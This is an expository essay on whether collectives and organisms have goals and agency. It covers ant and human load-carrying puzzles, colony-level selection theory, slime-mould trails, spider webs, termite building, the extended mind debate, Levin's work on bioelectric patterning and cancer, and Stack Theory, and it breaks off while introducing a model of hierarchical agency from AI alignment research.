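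They describe this as a decision that takes both temperature and colony size into account. That seems to be a fair description of what the response depends on, but the dependence on size might be a side effect of how inhibition adds up. The colony would then have a threshold without having a reason for it. To argue for a goal, we would want to know whether a large colony does better by staying longer, perhaps because it loses more by moving. If staying longer only made large colonies lose more brood to the heat, calling their higher threshold a goal would be misleading.

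### Carrying a load through a maze

Many collective tasks have no equivalent for an individual. A neuron, for example, never has to do what a brain does. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* points out that carrying food is an exception, because the same ants carry small loads alone and large loads together. The roadmap therefore recommends puzzles that researchers can scale to the number of carriers.

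Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025), built a puzzle for longhorn crazy ants and people. Both had to get a T-shaped load through two narrow slits, which required turning it in the right order. The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* describes the task as a version of the "piano movers" problem from robotics. The ants worked alone, in groups of about seven, or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine, or in groups of 26. The people pulled on handles fitted with force meters, which Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* compares to ants holding on to a load.

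Large groups of ants did better at the puzzle than small groups or single ants. In a large group, the ants pulled in a common direction and kept to it after hitting a wall, so the load slid along the wall instead of returning to the same dead end. Dreyer and colleagues treat this shared direction as a short-term memory. The memory belongs to the group, because it isn't lost when an ant lets go, and the load keeps moving. People understood the puzzle and on average beat the ants, and even one person found it easier than a large group of ants did.

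The experimenters asked some human groups not to speak or gesture and had them wear masks and sunglasses. These groups chose obvious moves that everyone could agree on without discussion, such as pulling straight towards the exit, and did worse than people working alone. Groups that could communicate performed about as well as their average member, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. So a group of capable agents isn't automatically a more capable agent than its members. The silent groups still moved the load as a unit, but they could not use what their members understood.

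The ants' memory is good evidence that the group has a state of its own, but weaker evidence that it has a goal of its own. Each ant on her own would also carry a small piece of food towards the nest, so the group's goal could be the one its members already have. And if large groups kept sliding in the same direction just as persistently when it led away from the nest, their persistence would help them in this maze without being directed at getting home.

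*Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* describes an earlier experiment from the same line of research, in which ants carried a ring two centimetres across through a 70 by 50 centimetre arena strewn with small cubes. The experimenters scattered the cubes again before each trial, so the ants could not succeed by remembering a route. The ants found their way through quickly by collectively sensing a somewhat larger area than one ant could.

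*Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* describes a 2025 experiment in which longhorn crazy ants moved beads out of the way before the food reached them, particularly on the side towards the nest. In one series of trials, the food had to pass through a corridor three centimetres long. The experimenters ran 14 trials with a large load and an empty corridor, and 18 with a large load and 70 to 75 beads in the corridor. They also broke the food into crumbs that single ants could carry, and ran 12 trials with an empty corridor and 14 with a full one. The beads seriously obstructed the large load, and the ants had to remove most of them to get it through.

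The title describes the clearing as "goal-directed behavior emerging from collective cognition". The colony does seem to act on where the load will go, but a single ant might only be removing beads that she meets near fresh scent. We could test this by putting scent beside beads that are far from the load's route. If ants cleared those beads just as thoroughly, and kept doing so when it never helped, they would be responding to the scent rather than the route. The colony might still have the goal if it then stopped marking places where clearing didn't help.

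### When selection makes a colony a maximising agent

Even if a colony reliably gets what is good for it, we can still ask why its members behave in ways that serve it. Biologists often answer that natural selection favoured colonies that did well. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen (2009) work out when this answer is justified. They treat a group as an agent that uses its traits and behaviour to produce as many surviving offspring as possible, then check whether treating it this way correctly predicts which genes will spread.

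They begin with an equation that George Price published in the 1970s:

expected change in p = cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + average over groups of cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

Here p is how common a gene is in the population, pᵢⱼ is how much of it individual j in group i carries, and wᵢⱼ is that individual's expected number of offspring, scaled so that the population averages 1. The averages for group i are pᵢ and wᵢ. "Cov" stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The first term is selection between groups, and the second is selection within them.

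Suppose there are two groups of two insects, and one insect has a gene for taking more than its share. It has 1.3 offspring on average and its partner has 0.5, so their group averages 0.9. Both insects in the other group average 1.1. The first term, for selection between groups, is −0.025 because the group with the gene does worse. The second, for selection within groups, is 0.1 because the greedy insect does better than its partner. The terms add up to 0.075, so the gene rises from 25% to 32.5% of the population although it harms its group. Someone who assumed that groups maximise their offspring would have wrongly predicted that the gene would become less common.

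Gardner and Grafen list six links that should hold between selection and the maximising group, and check them in three cases:

| Link | Group of clones | No competition inside the group | Any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all groups do as well as possible, we expect no gene to become more or less common | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all groups do as well as possible, no rare new variant spreads | Yes | Yes | No |
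| If all groups fall equally short, we expect no gene to become more or less common | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all groups fall equally short, some rare new variant would spread | Yes | No | No |
| If groups differ, genes spread according to how well their groups do | Yes | Yes | No |
| If no gene is changing and no new variant could spread, all groups do as well as possible | Yes | No | No |

Clones in a group are genetically identical, so selection within the group has nothing to act on. In the middle column, members may differ genetically, but something ensures that they all have the same expected number of offspring. Two links still fail there because an improvement might require two different variants in the same group, and if both are rare, they will almost never occur together.

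Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, suggest that these two links might be recovered if we imagine a whole group of improved insects arriving from elsewhere. Okasha and Paternotte had also re-examined the conditions, and argued that the links can be understood in two ways and that the choice between them affects which groups count.

Twyman and Gardner extend the theory to colonies in which one queen does all the reproducing. All six links hold in their model, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. If the workers' genes have any influence, the workers must be at least slightly related to the queen, because a sterile worker's genes can reach the next generation only through a relative. If workers can lay eggs, or there are several queens, selection also acts within the colony and all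 six links fail.

Most animal groups fail these conditions because their members are not clones and compete to reproduce. Many insect colonies fail them too. In many bees, ants and wasps, workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and many ant colonies have several queens. Twyman and Gardner say that only some stingless bees and some ants are known to have one queen in full control of reproduction. Gardner and Grafen allow that the theory may still work as an approximation where competition is slight. Honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, and Gardner and Grafen think most of a honeybee colony's traits can be understood as serving the colony.

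They deny that the colony evolved this policing for its own good, because a colony is not a maximising agent until policing or something similar has removed the competition. They explain policing by the inclusive fitness of individual workers, which is each worker's effect on her relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related to her. Inclusive fitness could also explain other sacrifices, so a honeybee's fatal sting does not prove that the colony has a purpose of its own.

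Sterility doesn't settle the question either. Sterile workers can still conflict with their queen over how many males the colony should raise. Clonal raider ants have no sterile caste, but a colony descended from a single ant closely matches the first column of the table.

A colony that fails the conditions may still have goals. The conditions concern everything that selection might shape, but a nest move is one choice. The queen and workers of a swarm would all suffer if it split up or settled in a damp hole, so they may agree about where to live even if they disagree about males. Meeting the conditions is not enough for agency either, because the proofs concern how groups evolved, not whether a group senses or corrects anything today. Gardner and Grafen call their picture an analogy, so in Okasha's terms it supports the heuristic of treating colonies as agents more than the thesis that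 they are agents.

### Whether a goal explains anything

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne would probably accept all these findings and ask what the word "goal" adds to them. They argue in *Biological agency* that complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection account for everything supporters of biological agency want to explain. Recruitment, stop signals and the quorum explain how a swarm chooses a home, and selection explains why bees have these mechanisms. Saying that the swarm was trying to find a good home seems only to restate that it found one.

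They support this by arguing that it is circular to explain an outcome by a goal when our only evidence for the goal is that the behaviour had that outcome. We would need to identify the goal from some other observable feature of the system, and they doubt that we could find one without relying on natural selection. They conclude that for organisms without advanced minds, being goal-directed is just being adapted. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that talk of an organism's decisions is "just a convenient and compact way of referring to" a mechanism at work.

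Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replies that DiFrisco and Gawne have mistaken agency, a phenomenon, for a rival theory. We can describe photosynthesis as light absorption and electron transfer without rejecting it. Agency likewise has mechanisms, and selection gave organisms the capacity for it. Ball also argues that selection doesn't explain what an organism does on a particular occasion. It may explain why foxes chase hares, but whether a particular fox gives up depends on how hungry and tired it is and whether it has young to look after.

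Ball is right that explaining where a capacity came from differs from explaining how it works, but DiFrisco and Gawne appeal to mechanisms as well as selection, and a sufficiently detailed account of the fox's brain would cover its hunger and fatigue. The comparison with photosynthesis also assumes we already know what the phenomenon is. Kevin Mitchell and Henry Potter defend biological agency, but according to Quanta Magazine they think it still needs a proper scientific theory, and Potter wants ways to measure its different dimensions.

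Ball concedes that the point about circularity is a good one, but replies that circuits in the fox's brain govern the chase and that we can detect them whether or not the fox succeeds. We can give a similar answer for bees. An observer who counts dances can see which site is gaining support well before the swarm takes off, even if a storm then prevents the flight. The dances therefore identify the swarm's current choice independently of its outcome. To find out whether the swarm's more general goal is a *good* home, we need a causal test in which we change the quality of the sites and see whether the swarm's choice changes accordingly.

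Ball also warns that we can attribute agency to the wrong thing. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving shapes, and viewers described the shapes as chasing and fleeing. DiFrisco and Gawne use this kind of case to show how easily we see intentions that aren't there. Ball replies that there was an agent behind the movements, the person who made the film. The triangle that an experimenter could steer raised the same problem, and a colony's apparent purpose may likewise belong to its individual workers.

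Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh (2022) argued more broadly that an agency perspective would help to fill gaps in what biologists understand about inheritance and the origin of new traits. Sultan told Quanta Magazine that there is nothing "spooky" about this, because the agency in question results from physical processes and requires no conscious desires. That answers the accusation of mysticism, but it doesn't show that the perspective explains anything new. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda sets a stricter standard, requiring that agency be among the causes of what happens and that some explanations be impossible without it.

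Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take an intermediate position. To be a candidate for having goals, they argue, something must be able to maintain itself and reproduce when moved elsewhere in its normal environment, without having to be fitted into one particular place. Genes and hearts usually fail this test. Most organisms pass it, as do many insect colonies, which beekeepers show when they move a hive. The test helps exclude hearts but seems too strict if applied literally to a sterile worker ant, which can't reproduce anywhere but looks for food as purposefully as any other insect.

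It can be useful to explain something, even a heart, by a goal. Such explanations are short and suggest hypotheses, but they can mislead. For example, biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, so they overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

Explanations that cite a colony's goal and those that cite its mechanism are useful for different predictions. If we knew only that honeybee swarms aim to settle in one good home, we would expect a swarm whose scouts could not give stop signals to choose between two equally good sites as usual. The equations predict that it would remain divided, so here DiFrisco and Gawne are right to prefer the mechanism. But rock ants lead their nestmates by tandem running and honeybees dance, and someone who knew the colonies' goal but neither method could still predict that both will usually move into the better of two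 cavities, and that they will choose the other one if we swap the cavities' qualities beforehand.

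## Memory and control outside the body

An ant colony's scent marks help to steer its ants, although the marks lie outside the ants' bodies. A single cell can steer itself in much the same way. The slime mould *Physarum*, which has no nerves, creeps towards food by pumping its contents in that direction. It leaves a thick layer of nonliving slime wherever it goes.

In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested whether the slime mould uses its slime trail to keep track of where it has been. They first gave it a Y-shaped maze with the same food at the end of both arms. When one arm had slime on it, 39 of 40 slime moulds took the clean arm. When both arms had slime, the slime moulds crossed it anyway and showed no preference for either.

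In the main experiment, Reid and colleagues put sugar behind a U-shaped trap, and the sugar spread through the jelly on which the slime mould was moving. A slime mould that simply followed the sugar would enter the U and get stuck. Half of the dishes had clean jelly. In the rest, slime already covered the whole surface, so a slime mould's own trail did not stand out. On the clean jelly, 23 of 24 slime moulds (96%) reached the sugar within 120 hours, compared with only 8 of 24 (33%) on the slimy jelly, where they spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already explored.

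The slime coating does not seem to have slowed the slime moulds down or hidden the sugar from them. They moved equally fast on both surfaces, and when Reid and colleagues removed the barrier, all but one on each surface reached the sugar, in about the same time. So the trail seems to matter only when there is something to get around.

Reid and colleagues made the external part of the loop useless while leaving the organism intact, and its steering failed. This is close to the test someone would need to defend the view that such loops run through both organism and environment.

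### Whether the trail is a memory, and whose it is

*Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the slime mould, defines memory as the means of storing and retrieving information. The trail that the slime mould leaves behind fits this definition. The review also describes a memory inside the cell. Tubes near food grow thicker, and their thickness affects how the cell responds when it next finds food in that direction.

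In a follow-up experiment from 2013, slime moulds crossed slime to reach especially nutritious food. In *Memories without brains*, the philosopher Matthew Sims uses this result to answer the objection that slime moulds just have a reflex to avoid slime. The result shows that something else can outweigh the avoidance, but it doesn't quite refute the objection, because one reflex can also outweigh another.

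The trail also works for cells that did not make it. In the Y-shaped maze, the slime came from a culture of the same laboratory stock, not from the slime mould that was choosing. Sims concludes that the memory belongs to whichever cell uses it, and that slime no cell meets again is not a memory. He applies the same rule to a memory inside the body. In a 2016 experiment by David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour, slime moulds that had got used to salt fused temporarily with others that had not. After the cells separated, the inexperienced ones tolerated salt too.

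Sims compares such cases to people who follow maps and manuals that others wrote. The comparison seems apt, but it counts against calling every trail a memory. We wouldn't say that a traveller who finds her way with a stranger's map remembers the town. Similarly, a slime mould that avoids its own slime is using a record of its own past, but one that avoids another's slime is using a sign, even though the chemistry is the same in both cases.

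### Spiders that tune their webs

A spider can adjust her web after building it. Japyassú and Laland (2017) review experiments on these adjustments in *Extended spider cognition* and conclude that the web is part of the spider's cognitive system, the system that acquires, processes, stores and uses information.

Some of the experiments concern attention. Spiders pull harder on threads in the parts of the web where they catch more prey, and tight threads transmit vibrations better. Researchers let spiders build webs on movable supports and then shifted the supports to tighten some threads. The spiders responded faster to whatever touched those threads. Hungry spiders tighten their threads themselves, and then attack small fruit flies they would otherwise ignore. When researchers offered prey only on the horizontal threads, the spiders learned to pull those threads harder.

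A spider laying the sticky spiral of her web must repeatedly decide where to attach the next piece. She measures from threads already in place, so she can forget each measurement once she has used it. Japyassú and Laland ask us to imagine a spider that makes the same movements but leaves no silk. She would have to remember her whole path to avoid choosing the same attachment point twice. Real spiders still have to remember some things, such as how far they have just walked, but the web leaves them with much less to remember.

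Japyassú and Laland also look for signs of this saving in the brain. The small spiders of the genus *Argyrodes* steal food from other spiders' webs and no longer build their own. If web-building needed a lot of brain tissue, we would expect these spiders to have lost some of it, but relative to body size, their brains are as large as those of their web-building relatives. This fits the idea that the web did much of the processing the brain would otherwise have done, but the evidence is weak because stealing from other spiders may need as much brain tissue as building a web.

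### How termites coordinate their building

*Stigmergy* is coordination in which the marks or changes one animal leaves in its environment prompt the next animal's work. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the idea in 1959 to explain how termites build as if somebody were directing them. According to *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel*, later researchers mostly assumed that the marks were pheromones. In computer models, for example, termites add a "cement pheromone" to each pellet of soil, which makes other termites more likely to drop their pellets there.

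More recent work suggests that termites can start building without chemical marks to guide them. In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024) put groups of 50 workers and 5 soldiers of the species *Coptotermes gestroi* on a disc of damp clay with two small clay pillars in the middle. They scattered loose pellets, heated to remove any chemical marks, over the disc. The termites picked up pellets wherever they found them, but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and along the edge of the disc.

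The tip of a pillar is both high and sharply curved. To find out which mattered, Facchini and colleagues replaced the pillars with a wall whose top was equally high everywhere but curved most at its two ends. In 7 of 11 trials, the termites concentrated on the ends. But curvature could not easily explain what happened at the edge of the disc, which was almost flat.

Water evaporates quickly from both the tips and the edge. Facchini and colleagues showed this by wetting the clay with sodium bicarbonate solution and leaving the termites out. As the water evaporated, it left a white crust in the same places where termites had dropped their pellets. They also showed mathematically that evaporation close to a damp surface increases in proportion to curvature. A rule like "drop the pellet where the surface dries fastest" can therefore sustain itself, because new pellets make a tip rougher, which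 concentrates evaporation there even more.

This explains some earlier disagreements over whether the cue was humidity or curvature. One earlier study found termites most active in hollows, not on tips, but it did not separate digging from building, and Facchini and colleagues think it mainly detected digging. Their own experiments cover only the early stages of building, by small groups of one species on clay that never dried out. They don't rule out pheromones at other stages. On a dry wall, freshly dropped pellets would be damp and would attract more pellets for a while, which would be very hard to distinguish from the effect of a pheromone.

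If termites use evaporation, stigmergy need not involve anything like a message, because the shape of the clay and the physics of drying would determine where the next pellet goes. In these experiments, the termites built on pillars that the researchers had made. The clay therefore controlled part of what the termites did, even though it was not a record of anything the colony had done.

In *The Extended Organism* (2000), the physiologist J. Scott Turner gives a different reason for counting the mound as part of the colony. He treats the mounds of some African termites as organs. Millions of insects and the fungus they grow use up oxygen in the nest, and the mound helps to exchange stale air for fresh, somewhat as lungs do for an animal. The termites also keep repairing and reshaping it. Facchini and colleagues did not test this, since their termites belong to a species that nests underground,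 but they cite evidence that termites control the size of their pellets, which affects how porous the walls are and so how well air moves through a nest. Turner's argument doesn't require the mound to store information, since we count lungs as parts of an animal because of what they do for it, even though they don't store memories.

### The stick and the notebook

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson had asked a similar question about people. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), he asked whether a blind man who finds his way with a stick ends at the handle of the stick, at its tip, or somewhere in between. Bateson thought that any such line would divide what we want to explain. The street affects the stick, the stick affects the man's hand, the man takes a step, and his step changes what the stick touches next. We need this whole circuit to explain how he walks, but we can leave out the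 stick when we explain how he eats lunch.

So Bateson's boundary depends on which behaviour we are explaining. That is reasonable for explanations, but it would be strange for agents, because the agent would stop including the stick every time the man sat down. The stick also played no part in the man's decision to stop for lunch.

Clark and Chalmers offer a more general argument for their active externalism. Their *parity principle* says that a part of the world is part of someone's thinking if we would readily call what it does thinking if it happened in the head. They illustrate it with two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto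 what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They apply this to Otto's notebook, but not to every book, because he uses it constantly, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and because he accepted the information when he wrote it down.

Sims and Kiverstein (2021), in *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind*, apply the extended mind thesis to slime mould and argue that it doesn't require a nervous system. The cell's thickened tubes, like the slime trail it leaves behind, physically store information about its surroundings that later guides its movement. If we call the tubes a memory, it seems arbitrary not to call the trail one just because it is outside the cell. But the slime mould can't carry its trail around as Otto carries his notebook, and has to touch the slime to use it.

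### The coupling objection

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to a process does not make something part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat, for example, bends as the room warms up, but the air in the room is not part of the bending. Similarly, however much Otto's brain and notebook affect each other, it does not follow that any thinking happens on the page. They also want a "mark of the cognitive" that separates thinking from other processes. They propose that thinking must involve states with a meaning of their own, whereas the words in a notebook mean something only because people use them that way.

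Andy Clark replied that no one was claiming the notebook thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, yet it is part of a system that does. This is a good answer to the objection that a notebook is too simple to be part of a mind, but it doesn't tell us which of the many things that affect a brain are parts of the system.

Japyassú and Laland use the criterion of *mutual manipulability* to decide whether an outside object belongs to a cognitive system. It does if changing the object changes the animal's cognition and changing the animal's cognition also changes the object. A spider's web qualifies because tightening its threads changes what the spider attends to, and hunger, brain lesions and drugs all change the web. Amphetamine makes the spacing irregular, for example, and LSD makes webs unusually regular. They say that the criterion excludes the spider's prey, because altering the spider's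 brain would not immediately change which insects live nearby or how many there are. *The PROUST hypothesis*, a paper on smell, calls the criterion the accepted solution to "cognitive bloat", the worry that everything will count as part of the mind.

However, the criterion doesn't seem to answer Adams and Aizawa, because influence in both directions is still only coupling. Altering the spider's brain might not change the local insect population, but it could change what happens to a fly already in the web. The fly's struggles change the spider's behaviour, and her attack changes the fly's. By the criterion as stated, the fly would be part of her cognitive system, and two wrestlers would form one system as well.

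The criterion also leaves out parts of the spider. Some spiders have fine leg hairs that respond to the air movements of flying insects, and when researchers remove these hairs, the spiders no longer jump at passing prey. Japyassú and Laland include the web in the cognitive system but exclude such sense organs because the brain can't adjust them. That may be a useful way to divide up information processing, but the hairs are surely part of the spider that jumps, so a cognitive system, on this account, doesn't have the same boundary as an agent.

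### Places that predict behaviour

For people, whole places can do some of what a trail or a web does. Segundo-Ortin and Kalis, in *Agency in Behavior Settings*, describe the work of the psychologist Roger Barker, who began in 1947 to record the daily lives of children from Oskaloosa, Kansas. Barker and his colleagues expected to predict what a child would do from what other people had just said or done to her, but they found no reliable cues of this kind. They noticed instead that different children in the same place behaved more alike than one child did in different places. They could predict many aspects of a child's behaviour better from the place she was in, such as a drugstore, an arithmetic class or a basketball game, than from her individual tendencies.

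Barker called these places *behaviour settings*. A setting consists of a regular pattern of behaviour together with its time, place and objects. A shop building is a behaviour setting only when someone is buying or restocking something. The people in a setting keep it going partly by correcting one another and themselves, and it can continue when a different teacher or waiter takes over.

Barker's result depends on which places and people we compare. If he had recorded the children only in arithmetic classes, the place could not have explained any of the differences between them. Good prediction also doesn't show where the agent is, since the weather may be a better predictor than personality of whether someone carries an umbrella. Harry Heft, a psychologist sympathetic to Barker, adds that Barker's theory makes no predictions about any particular individual. It doesn't explain why someone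 enters a setting, leaves it or changes it.

Heft suggests that a person's agency emerges within a larger system, drawing on Edwin Hutchins' study of airline cockpits. Hutchins argued that the whole cockpit, with its crew and instruments, remembers the safe speeds for landing. Segundo-Ortin and Kalis object that the pilots are already agents who can decide to ignore the usual procedure, so the cockpit can't explain where agency comes from. The objection seems right, but the cockpit could still be a further agent with the pilots as subagents, just as an animal may be an agent even if its cells are agents too.

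Segundo-Ortin and Kalis prefer the view that agency belongs to individuals but that settings shape it. People learn from one another what it is appropriate to do, want and believe, and many of these norms make sense only in certain places. For example, nobody can play rugby without a pitch, a ball and other players. McGann, whose view they say is in line with Heft's, makes the stronger claim that agency is spread through the physical and social environment and "holds in situations". Barker's observations fit both views, so we can't use them to choose between the two.

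### From an outside memory to a larger agent

The slime mould experiments give good reason to think that the environment can hold part of an organism's memory. But to conclude that the agent is the organism plus its environment, we need a further premise, such as that whatever holds part of an agent's memory or helps control its behaviour is part of the agent.

Clark and Chalmers accept something like this premise. They argue at the end of their paper that Otto's beliefs help make him who he is. Since some of those beliefs are in his notebook, they conclude that Otto himself extends beyond his skin.

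As it stands, the premise is too broad. It would make slime left by one slime mould part of any other that avoided it, and a station's timetable part of every passenger who read it. It would also have made the clay pillars that Facchini and colleagues made part of the termite groups as soon as the termites started building on them.

We could instead require the system to maintain the outside part and adjust it to serve the system's needs. The slime mould's trail probably fails this requirement, because the cell leaves slime wherever it crawls and then moves on. The web does better, since the spider repairs it and retunes it when she is hungry. So does the mound, if Turner is right about what it does for the colony. This version of the premise resembles organisational closure, and it has a similar difficulty in settling how far the system extends. People repair their houses and turn up the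 heating when they are cold, but few think their houses are parts of them.

Something can be part of an agent even if the agent can do without it. A spider that loses a leg can go on hunting, and the leg does nothing on its own, but it was still part of the spider. So the fact that a spider can abandon her web and build another, while the web does nothing without her, doesn't show that the spider is the whole agent.

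A better reason to leave the web out of the agent is that including it adds no new goal or source of action. The spider starts the attack, and she starves if it fails. Japyassú and Laland themselves say that extended cognition always works together with central control and can't entirely replace it. We need the web to explain what she notices, whether we call it part of the agent or something the agent uses.

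Whether an object or trace outside the body is part of an organism or only something it uses matters more when several organisms use it. If a slime trail is part of every slime mould that steers by it, two slime moulds that avoid the same trail are overlapping agents. If they only use the trail, they are separate agents in a shared environment.

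## Describing several scales when agents overlap

Most accounts of how small agents make up larger ones place cells inside organs, organs inside animals and animals inside groups, as stacked Markov blankets do. They can't describe agents that overlap, such as two slime moulds that share a trail. There is evidence for nesting, though, because bodies often correct themselves at a larger scale than any of their cells. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Michael Levin (2019) describes tadpoles whose eyes and jaws experimenters had displaced. The organs moved along unusual paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog face. Levin also describes kidney tubules, which normally have about ten cells around their circumference. If experimenters make the cells much larger, a single cell bends round on itself to form a tubule of the same width.

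Levin defines an individual as the set of parts that work together towards a particular goal. He uses "goal" to mean a state that a feedback system keeps or restores, which need not involve a conscious wish. To compare very different individuals, he plots the limits of what each can sense and try to change, with distance on one axis and time on the other. He calls the region inside these limits a *cognitive light cone*, after the physics diagrams that show which events can affect one another. A tick has a small cone because it has little memory and senses only what is next to it. A dog remembers a good deal, but Levin thinks we could never get it to care about something two weeks or several miles away. A human's cone can be much larger, since some people worry about the eventual fate of the sun.

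The cone shows how far an agent's goals reach, which is different from where the agent is. Two people who want to clean up the same river have overlapping cones but are still separate agents.

### A worm with a changed body plan

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. For *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues briefly disturbed the electrical signalling in fragments cut from the trunk. About 25% grew two heads, while 72% grew one head and looked normal. The normal-looking worms had changed too. According to the Allen Institute, when the researchers cut them up again, the pieces produced two-headed and one-headed worms in the same ratio.

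Durant and colleagues, quoted in The Scientist, found no difference between these one-headed worms and untreated ones in tissues, stem cell distribution or the activity of the main genes that set the body's direction. They concluded that the pattern of voltages across the body stored the altered plan. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes worms that grew two heads after a drug temporarily blocked the channels between their cells. The worms kept regrowing two heads when researchers cut them in plain water, long after the drug was gone.

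The number of heads is a property of the worm, not of any cell, so this is good evidence that some of what controls regrowth works at the scale of the whole body. It is less clear that having two heads is a goal of the worm. A second head does not obviously help it survive, so someone who derives norms from self-maintenance has no reason to say a two-headed worm has succeeded. The worm does have a goal in Levin's weaker sense, because the experimenters seem to have changed a setting that the body then restores, like turning the dial on a thermostat.

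### Cancer as a return to smaller goals

Levin uses the same idea to explain cancer. Neighbouring cells exchange electrical and chemical signals through channels called gap junctions, which lets them work together on large goals, such as maintaining an organ for decades. If a cell loses contact with the others, its goals shrink to its own growth and survival over a much shorter time, and it treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. In Levin's terms, the cell is no more selfish than before, but its self is smaller.

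This predicts that breaking communication between cells should promote tumours and restoring it should suppress them. Some evidence fits, such as the finding that mice lacking one of the proteins that form gap junctions get 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumours. The state of distant cells also seems to matter. In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, Chernet and Levin (2014) gave tadpoles a human cancer gene and found fewer tumours when they changed the voltage of cells far from the ones carrying it.

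A later experiment from the same laboratory is harder to reconcile with the prediction. Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, again used a cancer gene to produce tumours in frog embryos, and blocked gap junctions in different places. Blocking them on the same side as the cancer gene reduced the share of embryos with tumours by 6.6%, and blocking them throughout the embryo reduced it by 5.8%. Blocking them only on the opposite side had the largest effect, a reduction of 15.8%. Making the cells better connected, either throughout the embryo or away from the tumour, made tumours more common. The tumours were also still connected to normal tissue, since dye passed from one to the other through gap junctions in all five embryos that the researchers tested.

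So a cell's goals don't simply grow with the number of its connections. Chernet and colleagues suggest that specific patterns of isolation may be necessary to suppress tumours. If they are right, Levin's account would have to specify in advance which patterns enlarge a cell's goals and which shrink them. The effect of voltage also has a chemical explanation that doesn't involve goals. According to *Xenopus Models of Cancer*, the change in voltage may lead tumours to absorb more butyrate, a substance that slows cell division.

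Cancer cells don't always go back to living singly, either. In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues describe ovarian cancers that spread through the body as clusters of cells, some of which may already be joined together when they set out. Levin allows for intermediate cases, such as tumours that contain teeth and hair.

### How much the lower layers leave open

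*Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Michael Timothy Bennett, 2024) gives the nested picture a mathematical form called Stack Theory. Bennett compares living bodies, in which cells adapt along with the organs they make up, with computers, in which the software may learn but the hardware usually stays fixed. Bennett argues that adaptation at lower levels gives bodies an advantage, because a layer can adapt only as far as the layer below allows.

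Suppose a tissue has three cells, and its lowest layer can impose three conditions: cell 1 contracts, cell 2 contracts, and cell 3 contracts. A *statement* is any set of conditions that can hold together, including the empty set, so there are eight statements. A *policy* is a statement that the layer commits to, and its *weakness* is the number of statements that contain it. Each statement that contains the policy then becomes a single condition in the next layer's vocabulary.

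| Policy of the lower layer | Weakness | Statements available one layer up |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 8 | 2⁸ = 256 |
| Cell 1 contracts | 4 | 2⁴ = 16 |
| Cells 1 and 2 contract | 2 | 2² = 4 |
| All three cells contract | 1 | 2¹ = 2 |

Bennett measures a layer's adaptability by its *utility*, ε, which is the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of outputs that count as correct, |O|. No policy can be weaker than the number of statements available, so

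ε + |O| ≤ 2^w

where w is the weakness of the policy one layer down. Bennett calls this the Law of the Stack.

The law sets a ceiling for the upper layer but doesn't guarantee that the layer will reach it. Bennett adds that raising the upper layer's utility requires a weaker policy below, but this follows only if the upper layer is already at its ceiling. The ceiling also counts statements separately even when they imply the same thing about the cells. In the second row of the table, "cells 1 and 2 contract" and "cells 1 and 3 contract" are separate conditions in the upper vocabulary, but imposing both just means that all three cells contract. Only five of the 16 statements differ in what they imply about the cells. The law still supports a modest version of Bennett's claim, since an upper layer can do very little if the layer below leaves nothing undecided.

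Stack Theory also defines when parts form a collective. Each part has a set of policies that work for it, and the collective has an identity if at least one policy works for all of them. If too many constraints from above rule out every shared policy, the parts can continue only in smaller groups, which Bennett calls splinters. Bennett describes this as "cancer-like", but only by analogy. The cause here is too many constraints, whereas in Levin's account it is too little contact between parts.

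Splinters can overlap without being nested. Suppose three singers want to rehearse. One is free on Monday and Tuesday evenings, another on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the third on Monday and Wednesday. No evening suits all three, but every pair has an evening in common. Each singer alone is a splinter, but the largest splinters are the three pairs, any two of which share a singer.

### Whether agents are alike at every level

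Some researchers in AI alignment want a more general theory of *hierarchical agency* that covers any agent composed of other agents. They hope it could unify the study of such agents, as game theory unified the study of conflict in warfare, gambling and board games. The theory would have to meet three requirements. It should represent agents at every level by the same type of mathematical object, so that a firm is the same kind of thing as its employees and not, say, a contract between them. It should be expressive enough for real cases, including firms whose beliefs differ from those of their staff. And it should represent intentions, so that it can describe a firm that wants its employees to be more loyal.

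A simple model offered in reply starts from the question of when several agents count as one. Suppose an agent has made a decision d*. We can attribute an intention to it if there is some belief ζ and some utility function u for which d* is the only best choice:

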